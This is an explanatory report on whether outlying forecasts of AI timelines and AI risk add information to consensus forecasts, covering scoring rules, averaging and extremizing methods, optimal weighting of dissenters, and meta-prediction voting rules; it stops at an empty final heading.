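# Minority forecasts of AI progress and risk, and whether they add information to the consensus

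## What a minority forecast is and what it would mean for it to carry information

A forecast of AI progress is either a probability for a stated event or the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. Research institutes collect these forecasts from panels, while small groups and AI companies publish their own. Prediction market prices serve the same purpose. Most readers see only the consensus forecast, which summarizes a group's views as a median, an average or a market price. A minority forecast lies far from the consensus. Someone who makes one may expect very capable AI much sooner or much later than the group does, or think it far more or far less dangerous. If minority forecasts hold information that the consensus loses, readers who see only the consensus are less well informed than they could be.

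### The present spread

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts a standing panel made in April and May 2026. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in earlier, mostly geopolitical, forecasting tournaments. They forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and a median year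 of 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional, so a forecaster who held exactly the median expert's answers would give only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% times 50%), and would not reach 50% until some years later.

The AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes scenarios and regular forecast updates, forecasts much earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gives median dates for an "automated coder" of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland). The three moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), where Brendan Halstead put 60% on an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

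These are forecasts of different events. An automated coder exists once an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That covers one occupation at one kind of company, while the panel's AGI covers every desk job in the economy. Someone could consistently expect the automated coder in 2028 and the panel's AGI in 2045. The August forecasts also assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, whereas the panel's answers have to allow for whatever governments do.

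So definitions explain part of the two-decade gap, but not all of it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different dates. Language models drafted this review, and researchers at RAND checked and revised it.

### Resolution, calibration and scores

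A median date of mid-2028 means a 50% chance of arrival by then, so an arrival in 2031 would not refute it. To check a forecast, somebody has to turn it into a probability for an event with a deadline and then wait for the question to resolve, which happens when the known outcome settles it. Halstead's 60% is conditional on governments not slowing AI development, so if they do slow it, the question can't resolve and nobody can score the forecast. The panel's AGI question is unusual in a different way, because it resolves according to what a majority of future panelists believe.

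If the condition holds, the forecast can be given a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if an automated coder exists by January 2030 and 0.6² = 0.36 if none does. Someone who forecasts 50% for every event scores 0.25 either way.

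The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and here higher is better. The same forecast scores ln 0.6 = −0.51 if the coder arrives in time and ln 0.4 = −0.92 if it does not.

The two scores give similar results for most forecasts but differ for confident dissenters. A forecaster who gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of −4.6. At 99.9%, the Brier score barely changes, to 0.998, but the log score drops to −6.9, and it keeps dropping without limit as the forecaster nears certainty. One very confident miss can therefore ruin a forecaster's overall log score, even over a long record, while only slightly worsening their overall Brier score.

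Both scores reward honesty. If a forecaster believes p and states q, the Brier score they should expect is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on what they state, and it is zero when q equals p. Shading the forecast towards the crowd or away from it therefore worsens their expected score.

Calibration is a weaker test. It requires, for example, that about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Even this test is hard to run for AI because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has too few resolved forecasts to calibrate on.

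### A minority of which group?

Whether a forecast is a minority view depends on the group it is compared with. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037. A forecast of 2028 is therefore typical of the superforecasters, but two years earlier than the experts' median and nine years earlier than the public's.

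Whether a forecast of AI risk is a minority view also depends on who is surveyed. A 5% chance that AI causes human extinction, or something comparably bad, is close to the median answer in surveys of AI researchers but many times the median among superforecasters.

The shift can be even larger inside a single company. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives that prediction about a 6% chance of being right. Kokotajlo's dates look extreme beside the panel's, but he and his colleagues mention AI company researchers who expect automated AI research sooner than they do.

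Comparing medians can also make a disagreement look bigger than it is. The median expert's answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% times 25%), so a forecaster whose median falls in the 2030s is predicting an outcome that the median expert already takes fairly seriously.

### Why forecasters deviate

A forecaster may differ widely from the consensus because of private evidence, a different model of the world, error, or a wish to be noticed, and readers can rarely tell which from the forecast alone.

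Staff at AI companies work with unreleased systems, so their forecasts may draw on private evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues give these insiders' early dates some weight. They argue that if nobody at the companies thought an automated coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do expect it must count a little in favour. The logic is right, but the evidence could be very weak, because these companies employ many people and a few would probably hold that view whether or not it were true. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't rely on the argument heavily either, and they note that many other researchers expect later dates.

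Forecasters who agree on all the facts can also reach different forecasts because they reason from those facts differently. Lifland and colleagues give an example that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's median values are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives spring 2028 when counted from August 2026. Someone who accepts all of this but thinks a doubling time of ten months is more realistic gets early 2030, while someone who doubts that the trend will hold can't get a date from it.

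Error includes misread questions, faulty models and ordinary overconfidence. Lifland allows for it in his own work: he pushes his dates later than the group's model gives, on the grounds that the model probably contains mistakes nobody has found. He did the same with an earlier model, which put a superhuman coder at December 2028 where he said 2030, and he now thinks 2030 looks more right. (That is his own verdict, on an event that has not happened yet.)

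The least flattering reason for a minority forecast is the wish to be noticed. A forecaster who repeats the consensus and is right shares the credit with everyone else, while one who is right alone gets all of it, and audiences forget most of the misses. A forecaster can therefore gain by stating 90% while believing 60%, even though this worsens the expected score under both scoring rules. Dramatic sceptics face this temptation as much as dramatic alarmists do. Forecasters who fear looking foolish instead stay close to the consensus, which makes it look firmer than the evidence behind it.

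A minority forecast gives the group information it lacked when it comes from private evidence or a better model, and adds noise when it comes from error. Exaggeration falls in between. A reader who knew how much a forecaster exaggerates could correct for it and recover a useful belief, but readers seldom know that.

### Added information

Added information is the improvement in expected accuracy when somebody combines a forecast with the consensus, compared with using the consensus alone. This is not the same as beating the consensus. Here is an invented example with two questions:

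| | Consensus | Minority forecaster | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A (happened) | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Question B (did not happen) | 20% | 70% | 45% |
| Mean Brier score (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The minority forecast is less accurate than the consensus, but the average of the two is more accurate than either because their large errors fall on different questions. Each is nearly right on one question and badly off on the other, with the consensus missing on question A and the minority forecast on question B.

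A forecaster with a superb record adds nothing if their forecasts always match the consensus. A dissenter who makes the same errors as the consensus, only larger, makes the combined forecast worse. The best weight for a dissenter depends on how large both sets of errors are and how strongly they are correlated. Because the definition concerns *expected* accuracy, a single striking success is weak evidence that a dissenter is useful, and it takes many resolved questions to distinguish usefulness from luck.

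A reader who thinks a dissenter is probably wrong may still be correct to shift their own forecast a few points toward the dissenter's.

### How much to defer

How far to shift is an old dispute, and two writers who have argued about it at length make good starting points.

Gregory Lewis defends a strong form of what he calls epistemic modesty, in which a person's own impression of a question should weigh no more in their final belief than that of any one equally able person, and less than that of someone better placed to know. He argues from symmetry, using an example in which two equally good judges have shared all their evidence on whether a tree is an oak, but one says 80% and the other says 40%. An outsider who knew only this would settle on 60%, having no reason to favour either. The judges have no reason to favour either opinion except that one is their own, so they should also settle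 on 60%.

He also argues from statistics that if people's errors are independent and centred on the truth, the error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. Averaging ten people's judgements cuts the error to about a third, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. He adds that spotting a flaw in the experts doesn't help readers unless they are free of it and at least as good as the experts in other respects.

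Lewis still thinks dissenters deserve some attention. He compares the best contrarians to venture capitalists, whose bold guesses succeed more often than chance would predict but less than half the time. When a good contrarian attacks a consensus, he thinks people should become less confident in it, but not so much that they change sides. In this report's terms, he expects the better minority forecasters to add some information and to be wrong most of the time.

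The statistical argument for deference looks weakest for AI. Forecasters read the same benchmark charts and each other's work, so their errors are surely not independent, and a hundred forecasts may be only as informative as a much smaller number of independent ones. It is also unclear whose average to adopt when experts, superforecasters and company staff disagree. Lewis concedes that choosing and weighting the expert groups can lead a modest person back into the arguments they hoped to avoid by deferring.

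Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) starts from incentives. Yudkowsky defers completely to the market on the short-term relative prices of large American stocks, because anyone who spots an error there can make a fortune by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price. His counterexample is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money. Its governors earned no bonus for economic growth, nobody else controlled the money supply, and investors had already priced in the bad policy. An error could therefore persist, and he felt free to side with the economics bloggers who said the bank was wrong. After new leadership reversed the policy, real growth was 2.3%, following a falling trend.

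One growth figure after one policy change is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself calls the example cherry-picked. He also acknowledges wrong predictions, including a bet he lost to a friend who thought AI performance on certain measures would improve faster than Yudkowsky expected.

Later in the book he disputes the symmetry argument. He argues that people know more about their own reasoning than that they think well of it. They also know their training and past results, and they should use all of that. Treating themselves as random members of the class "people who trust their own judgment", which includes cranks, discards evidence. He is still willing to defer to others. He describes a colleague whose advice proved right when his usual ways of judging such disputes had favoured his own view, and he has been slower to overrule her since.

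Yudkowsky's test implies that the median of an expert panel deserves much less deference than a stock price, since nobody gets rich by correcting it. That seems right, but it shows only that the median could be wrong, not which dissenter knows the direction of the error. Lewis places the crux roughly here, because confident dissent requires both that expert groups fail fairly often and that an outsider can tell where. The Bank of Japan story supports the first claim better than the second, and the natural way to test the second is with a track record.

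Working forecasters tend to mix their own reading of the evidence with deference to other forecasters, which creates a problem for anyone who wants to combine their views. The surveys of Anthropic's employees that Lifland and colleagues use suggest that uplift minus one doubles about every three and a half months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo uses a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. That may well improve his own forecast, but a reader who then averages Kokotajlo's date with Lifland's counts Lifland's opinion more than once, and the average looks better supported than it is. Lewis proposes that each person keep two numbers, one based only on their own reading of the evidence and one that also takes in everybody else's. The second is the one to act on, though the first is usually the one to publish.

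## How averaging rules weight outlying forecasts

An aggregation rule is a formula that combines many forecasts into one. Anyone who publishes a consensus forecast has to choose a rule, and the choice largely determines how far a dissenter can move the result. Under some common rules a lone dissenter has no influence, while under others one person can override everyone else.

### Five rules applied to one panel

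Suppose ten people forecast whether an event will happen, and nine say 1% while one says 50%.

If nine forecasters give a probability of 1% and one gives 50%, the median is 1%. The median is the middle forecast when they are sorted by size or, with an even number of forecasts, the average of the middle two, which are both 1% in this case. A trimmed mean drops an equal number of forecasts from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end removes the 50% forecast, so the trimmed mean is also 1%. The arithmetic mean includes all ten forecasts, which gives (9 × 1% + 50%) / 10 = 5.9%.

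The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). If nine forecasters say 1% and one dissenter says 50%, the odds are 1/99 for each of the nine and 1 for the dissenter. The tenth root of the product of all ten odds is about 0.016, which converts back to a probability of about 1.6% using odds / (1 + odds). The same answer comes from averaging the logarithms of the odds, which are −4.6 for each of the nine and 0 for the dissenter. Their average is −4.14, which also corresponds to about 1.6%. Writers therefore also call this rule averaging the log-odds, or logarithmic pooling.

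Extremizing pushes an aggregate further from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 2.5, log-odds of −4.14 become −10.3, a probability of about 0.003%, or one in 31,000.

The highest of these results is about 1,800 times the lowest, from the same ten forecasts. The gaps stay large as more forecasters join the dissenter:

| Forecasters at 50% (the rest at 1%) | Median | Trimmed mean | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Geometric mean, log-odds × 2.5 |
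|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1% | 1% | 5.9% | 1.6% | 0.003% |
| 2 of 10 | 1% | 7.1% | 10.8% | 2.5% | 0.01% |
| 4 of 10 | 1% | 19.4% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| 6 of 10 | 50% | 31.6% | 30.4% | 13.7% | 1% |

The median stays the same if four out of ten forecasters dissent, and moves to 50% if six do. It also doesn't depend on how far a dissenter's forecast is from the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 for AGI is a median, so an expert on that panel who moved their forecast from 2045 to 2027 would not have changed it.

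In the last column, six people out of ten say 50% and the result is still 1%. A forecast of 50% has log-odds of zero, so it only pulls the average log-odds toward zero, and extremizing then pushes the average back. This is reasonable if people say 50% because they have no idea, but it seems wrong when someone says 50% about an event that everybody else thinks is remote, since that person is making a strong claim.

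The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds also favour different dissenters. If the panel is reversed, so that nine people say 50% and one says 1%, the arithmetic mean is 45.1% and the geometric mean of odds is 38.7%. If the dissenter drops to one in a million, the arithmetic mean falls only to 45.0%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 20.1%. So for an unlikely event, the arithmetic mean gives most influence to whoever thinks it likely, and the geometric mean of odds gives most to whoever is surest that it won't happen.

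A single forecast of 0% forces the pooled forecast to 0%, whatever the other nine forecasters say, because it means odds of zero and so makes the product of the odds zero. A single forecast of 100% likewise forces the pooled forecast to 100%, and if one forecaster says 0% and another says 100%, the pooled forecast is undefined. The usual fix is to replace 0% with some small number, but the result then depends on that number, which nobody on the panel chose. With nine people at 50%, replacing the 0% with 0.1% gives a pooled forecast of 33%, and replacing it with one in a million gives 20%.

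### When the arithmetic mean is right

The appropriate averaging rule depends on how the forecasters arrived at their numbers. If one of the ten has a correct model of the event, the other nine have nothing useful to add, and nobody can tell whose model is correct, then each forecaster has a one in ten chance of having the correct model. The probability of the event is then the sum of the forecasts, each multiplied by one tenth, which is the arithmetic mean, 5.9%.

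Mennen's *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument and adds one about consistency. Suppose three experts forecast which one of three events, A, B or C, will happen. Each gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, the pooled forecast for each event ought to be one third, but the geometric mean of odds gives 32.5%, so the three forecasts add up to only about 97%. A commenter suggested rescaling them to add up to 100%. Mennen replied that the forecast for A would then rise merely because somebody had also asked about B and C. The objection is correct, but the error here is less than one percentage point, and people often pool forecasts on a single yes-or-no question, where the problem doesn't arise.

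The commenters also showed how little one can learn about an outlying forecast from the numbers alone. In one example, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in a hundred, which would make a cheap ticket a bargain. The tenth person is plainly confused, and a median or trimmed mean would limit the effect of their error. The reply kept the numbers but changed the question to whether someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within the year. Nine people work out how rare a sequence of that length should be and say one in 100 million. The tenth says one in ten after looking up the sequence in a database and finding it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, so the median would discard the only forecast that contains any information.

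### When averaging log-odds is right

Pooling odds by their geometric mean has the advantage that, when forecasters agree on what a new piece of evidence means, the panel reaches the same result whether they update before or after pooling. Bayes' rule multiplies a forecaster's odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. If everyone multiplies their odds by the same ratio, the geometric mean changes by that factor too.

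With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on whether forecasts are updated before or after they are averaged. Suppose nine forecasters give 1% and a dissenter gives 50%, for a mean of 5.9%, and all ten then receive evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. If each forecaster updates first, the nine move to 3.9% and the dissenter to 80%, so the new mean is 11.5%. Applying the same evidence to the original mean gives 20.1%. Pooling by the geometric mean of odds gives 6.0% in either order.

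Mennen objects that the members shouldn't keep equal weights. A member who gave the event a 50% chance also thought the evidence more likely to appear than a member who gave it 1%, so the dissenter should get more weight when it does appear. If exactly one member has the correct model, the dissenter's chance of being that person rises from 10% to about 21%, and the reweighted mean is 20.1%, which matches the other route. The arithmetic mean can therefore also handle new evidence, as long as the weights are updated each time. The geometric mean of odds stays consistent when the weights stay equal, but only by treating the evidence as irrelevant to who is the better forecaster.

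Another argument for odds pooling applies when forecasters see different amounts of the same evidence. One of Mennen's commenters simulated a process that slowly reveals the outcome, with each forecaster checking it once at a random time. Forecasters who check later know more and, on average, give more extreme forecasts, so giving extreme forecasts more influence improves the result. Averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. The commenter added that extremizing would make no sense here, because the best-informed forecaster already knows everything the others know.

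That result depends on everyone having started from 50%. Mennen gives an example in which the less extreme forecast reflects stronger evidence. Two experts predict the next twenty flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million, while the other gives a particular sequence a 10% chance. The 10% forecast is closer to 50%, but only the second expert claims to know something remarkable about the coin. A high probability of an AI catastrophe, or of AGI within two years, can likewise be a claim to strong evidence if most people start from a low probability.

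Each mean also suits one of the scoring rules in the previous section. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%, and a reader with no way to choose between them picks one at random. Using the arithmetic mean, 30%, would improve the reader's expected Brier score by 0.04 however the question resolves. Using the geometric mean of odds, 25%, would improve the expected log score by 0.11 however it resolves. No other forecast guarantees a larger improvement under the same score. Someone who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.01% therefore has a reason to prefer the geometric mean, since the log score is far more sensitive to that difference.

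### When extremizing is right

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why the arithmetic mean of sensible forecasts can be too close to 50%. One reason is that random errors can move a forecast further towards 50% than away from it. If the best possible forecast is 99%, an error upwards can add at most one percentage point, while an error downwards can subtract dozens, so the errors lower the mean. The median avoids this bias as long as errors in the two directions are equally common.

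The other reason, which also affects the median, is that careful forecasters hold back from confident numbers when they know they are missing information. If ten people each say 60% based on different evidence, each forecast may be exactly what that person's evidence warrants, but someone who had seen all the evidence would be much more confident. In the model that Baron and colleagues use, each forecaster multiplies their log-odds by some c below 1 to allow for what they don't know. Multiplying the group's log-odds by 1/c recovers the forecast that all the evidence supports.

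Data from the first year of a large geopolitical forecasting tournament fit this account. Baron and colleagues calculated which factor, applied to the median forecast, would have given the best Brier score on 80 questions. It was 1.78 for people who rated themselves as more expert on a question and 2.34 for the rest. This order is expected because people who think they know most of what there is to know should moderate their forecasts less. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, developed a similar formula with a single adjustable parameter. It beat several widely used rules when they tested it on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people.

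The right pooled forecast depends on whether the forecasters' evidence is independent and on what probability they started from. Mennen illustrates this with two experts who hold independent evidence and both say 25%. If both started at 50%, each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the event. Their combined evidence is 9 to 1 against, so the right pooled forecast is 10%. If both started at 10%, each has found evidence of 3 to 1 in favour, and the right pooled forecast is 50%.

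The same reasoning gives very different answers for the panel of ten, depending on the probability the forecasters started from. If they all started at 1%, nine have learned nothing and the tenth has found evidence strong enough to raise 1% to 50%, so the right pooled forecast is 50%. If they all started at 50%, nine have each found independent evidence of 99 to 1 against, and the pooled probability is about one in a billion billion. Standard extremizing assumes a starting point of 50%, so it may push the consensus in the wrong direction on a question such as human extinction, where few people would start there.

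The case for extremizing the average of AI forecasts (moving it closer to 0% or 100%) is weak because the forecasters share many of their sources. If ten forecasters all read the same benchmark chart and say 60%, the correct pooled forecast is 60%.

### How much weight a dissenter earns

None of these rules uses information about how accurate the forecasters are. If their past errors are available, a formula that the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published in 1969 gives the best weight for a dissenter.

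Let the consensus have a typical error of C (the square root of its average squared error) and the minority forecaster a typical error of M, and let r be the correlation between the two sets of errors. Assume that neither forecast is too high or too low on average. Give the minority a weight w and the consensus the remaining 1 − w. The expected squared error of the combination is then

(1 − w)²C² + w²M² + 2w(1 − w)rCM.

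Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w = (C² − rCM) / (C² + M² − 2rCM).

Suppose the consensus is typically off by 10 percentage points and the minority forecaster by 20, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The numerator of the minority forecaster's weight is 100 − 40 = 60 and the denominator is 100 + 400 − 80 = 420, so the weight is about 14%. If the consensus is 30% and the minority forecast is 50%, the combined forecast is about 33%.

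With a correlation of 0.6, the numerator becomes 100 − 120 = −20 and the denominator 260, so the weight is about −8%. A negative weight moves the estimate away from the dissenter's forecast, to about 28.5% in this case. This happens because the dissenter's errors are large and closely follow those of the consensus, so when the dissenter is far above the consensus, the consensus is probably a little too high as well.

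The denominator is positive unless the two sets of errors are identical, so the sign of the weight depends only on the numerator. The minority forecaster gets a positive weight exactly when r, the correlation between the two sets of errors, is less than C/M, the ratio of the consensus's error to the minority forecaster's. A forecaster with twice the consensus's error needs a correlation below 0.5, and one with four times its error needs a correlation below 0.25. A minority forecaster who is at least as accurate as the consensus always gets a positive weight, unless their errors are identical.

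In the first example, the best combination reduces the typical error only modestly, from 10 points for the consensus alone to 9.6. It is also easy to give the dissenter too much weight. A simple average of the two has a typical error of 12 points, and any weight above about 29%, twice the best weight, produces a larger error than ignoring the dissenter. In practice, the dissenter may already be part of the consensus. One of ten people in an arithmetic mean has 10% of the weight, so anyone applying the formula should first calculate the consensus without the dissenter.

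Estimating r is harder. With twenty resolved questions, an estimated correlation of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.2, so the true figure could easily be 0 or 0.4, which imply weights of 20% and 6% respectively. Few people who forecast AI have close to twenty resolved questions that also have a consensus forecast, and this shortage makes it hard to weight them by past performance in any other way.

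Where there is enough data, a less accurate forecaster can receive substantial weight. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs several language-model agents on the same question. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the system had a Brier score of 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111. The best combination gave the system about a third of the weight (95% interval 12% to 47%) and scored 0.106. By the formula above, these figures imply that the errors of the system and the market had a correlation of about 0.8. Although that correlation is high, the system would have received positive weight at anything below about 0.94, because it was nearly as accurate as the market.

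### Protecting against the worst case

Often nobody knows how large the forecasters' errors are, how correlated they are, or who has seen what evidence. In 2018, Itai Arieli and colleagues asked which rule for combining forecasts would do least badly in that situation. In their setup, an aggregator sees only the forecasts of two honest and competent people, and an imaginary opponent picks the arrangement of evidence behind those forecasts that maximizes the rule's regret. Regret is how much the rule's expected squared error exceeds that of someone who had seen all the evidence and knew how it arose.

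*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that, if the opponent faces no restrictions, the best possible rule has a worst-case regret of 0.25, which is no better than always answering 50%. For example, if two people each see a different fair coin toss and are asked whether the results match, each will honestly say 50%. Together they know the answer, but no formula can extract it from two forecasts of 50%.

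The results are much better when, given the true outcome, one forecaster's evidence doesn't help predict the other's. Under that restriction, Arieli and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee a regret below about 0.0225, and found one that guarantees a regret of at most 0.0260. The ideal pooled odds are the product of the two forecasters' odds divided by the odds they both started from. The aggregator doesn't know those starting odds, so the rule estimates the starting probability as the average of the two forecasts. For forecasts of 1% and 50%, that estimate is 25.5% and the pooled forecast is 2.9%. The geometric mean of odds would give 9.1%, and the arithmetic mean of the forecasts 25.5%.

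Chen and colleagues study a harder version of the problem. Earlier work assumed that enough evidence would settle the outcome. In their version, the evidence concerns a hidden condition that only makes the event more or less likely, as air pressure does for rain, so even complete evidence might support a forecast no firmer than 30% or 70%. That seems closer to the position of someone forecasting AI. Chen and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a regret below about 0.0234 in this setting, and they give a rule based on a weighted sum of log-odds that achieves 0.0255. The older rules they tried all had regrets above 0.03.

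The result covers only two forecasters and assumes that both reason perfectly from what they have seen. The guarantee of about 0.025 is also loose, because the gap between the mean and the median on real questions in this field is usually smaller than that.

*Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) shows how much better an aggregator can do when it knows each forecaster's habits. In its example, three situations are equally common. One expert can't tell the first two apart and says 30% in both, then 70% in the third. The other says 10% in the first and 60% in the second and third. Both are perfectly calibrated. Since the event has a 10% chance in the first situation and an average chance of 30% across the first two, it must have a 50% chance in the second. The aggregator can therefore forecast 10%, 50% or 70%, which is more informative than either expert. When the experts say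 30% and 60%, the right answer is 50%, and no general-purpose average would have identified it. The aggregator has to know how each expert responds in every kind of situation. A hospital with years of case records might know this, but AI forecasting has no comparable records.

### Median against mean on real questions

In 2021, Jaime Sevilla, an AI forecasting researcher, started a long argument on the Effective Altruism Forum by recommending the geometric mean of odds as the default averaging rule. He relied mainly on results from the geopolitical tournament, the consistency property described above, and the objection that an arithmetic mean wastes the information in very low forecasts. His critics answered with many of the cases in this section, and the discussion also produced some data.

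One participant scored the rules on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The mean Brier scores with every forecaster weighted equally were 0.138 for the arithmetic mean, 0.134 for the median and 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved them to 0.122, 0.121 and about 0.117. The geometric mean of odds scored best both times, which favoured Sevilla, but the weighting mattered more than the rule, presumably because many people never update their old forecasts.

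Extremizing by multiplying the log-odds by 2.5 worsened the log score, although a later test with a factor of about 1.5 improved it. The participant who ran the first test pointed out that someone who picks the factor after seeing the answers will nearly always find one that helps. Metaculus forecasters had also been underconfident before 2020 and were much less so afterwards, so a factor that suited the older questions might hurt on new ones. Sevilla still tentatively came to favour extremizing. In his test on 899 questions, moving forecasts away from 36%, the share that had resolved "yes", gave better results than moving them away from 50%, and the best results overall. That fits Mennen's point about starting points, though nobody could have known the 36% in advance.

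In the tournament data, extremizing can reverse the ranking of the median and the mean. Among self-rated experts, Baron and colleagues found that the median had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean (0.176 against 0.187). After each was extremized with its own best factor, the mean did better (0.148 against 0.160). The less expert half showed the same reversal. One explanation is that the mean keeps some information about how far out the outlying forecasts are, which becomes useful once extremizing removes the pull towards 50%. But Baron and colleagues chose the factors using the same questions that they scored. They also left out one question that they considered misleading. The average forecast on that question was on the wrong side of 50%, which is where extremizing does the most damage.

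The choice of averaging rule has hardly mattered for automated forecasters. Alur and colleagues compared the rules on a set of questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new forecasting questions, by running their system ten times on each question. The arithmetic mean scored 0.1140, the trimmed mean 0.1142 and the median 0.1138, while a single run picked at random scored 0.1182 (lower is better). Averaging clearly helped, but the differences between the rules were negligible. Ten runs of one system use the same underlying model and search the same news, so they probably disagree less than people do. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the rules would compare on a panel with a real dissenter.

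Extremizing helped more. Multiplying the log-odds of the arithmetic mean by the square root of 3, about 1.73, improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. That factor comes from a theoretical analysis by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, so the gain wasn't inflated by fitting the factor to the results. Alur and colleagues attribute the improvement to language models giving forecasts too close to 50%, which is a different reason to extremize than forecasters having separate evidence.

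All these comparisons average over many questions, and on most of them the forecasters probably agreed well enough for any rule to work. A commenter in the forum discussion suggested repeating the Metaculus test only on questions with wide disagreement, which would test the value of minority forecasts much more directly. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that a plain average gets much information from dissenters. They separated the ways aggregation improves geopolitical forecasts and found that simple averaging works almost entirely by cancelling random noise. More elaborate methods, including prediction markets, also extracted more of the valid information scattered among the forecasters.

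Alur and colleagues also tried replacing the formula with a language model's judgement. They gave the model all ten forecasts, with the reasoning behind them, and asked it for a final answer. It scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean, and its written reasoning showed that it gave too much weight to outliers. They then had a model list the points on which the ten runs disagreed, search for evidence on those points, and replace the mean only when it was highly confident in the change. This version scored 0.1125. The improvement on the mean is small and was measured for one system on one set of questions, but it came from checking the claims behind the outlying forecasts.

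## Methods that ask forecasters to predict one another

No averaging rule can distinguish an informed dissenter from a confused one when both give the same number. Without a track record, one way to learn more is to ask each person to predict what the others will say, which researchers call a meta-prediction. People who know something unusual often know that it is unusual, so they expect to be outnumbered, while people who repeat common knowledge expect others to agree with them.

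### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) turned this idea into a voting rule in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Each person answers a yes-or-no question and estimates what percentage of the others will say yes. The organiser then picks whichever answer got more votes than people predicted on average. If 65% vote yes but the average estimate was 75%, the organiser picks no, the minority answer, because it got 35% of the vote against a predicted 25%.

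Their main example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The people who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be in the minority. The average estimate of the yes vote is therefore higher than the actual vote, so the method picks no. A majority also says yes when asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, but the average estimate is then lower than the actual vote, so the method picks yes.

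An example with two possible worlds, equally likely at the start, shows why this should work. The answer is yes in one world and no in the other. In the yes world 86% of people favour yes, and in the no world 65% do. Everyone knows these percentages but not which world they are in. By Bayes' rule, someone who favours yes gives the yes world a 57% chance (86 / (86 + 65)), and someone who favours no gives it a 29% chance (14 / (14 + 35)). Each person estimates the yes vote by averaging 86% and 65%, weighted by those chances, which gives 77% for a yes voter and 71% for a no voter.

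If the correct answer is no, 65% vote yes and the average estimate of the yes vote is about 75%. If the correct answer is yes, 86% vote yes and the average estimate is about 76%. In both cases, the correct answer gets a larger share of the vote than estimated. Other percentages would give the same result, because every estimate lies between the two possible yes votes, and the actual vote is always one of those two.

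Prelec and colleagues also prove that no formula using only people's answers and their confidence can always identify the right answer. They construct two questions on which two thirds of people say yes with 67% confidence and the rest say no with 83% confidence. The average probability of yes is 50% for both questions, but the right answer is no to one and yes to the other. The questions can be distinguished only by people's estimates of how others vote. The average estimate of the yes vote is 81% for one question and 42% for the other, while the actual yes vote is 67% on both. The proof covers every averaging rule discussed so far, including extremizing.

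### What the method assumes

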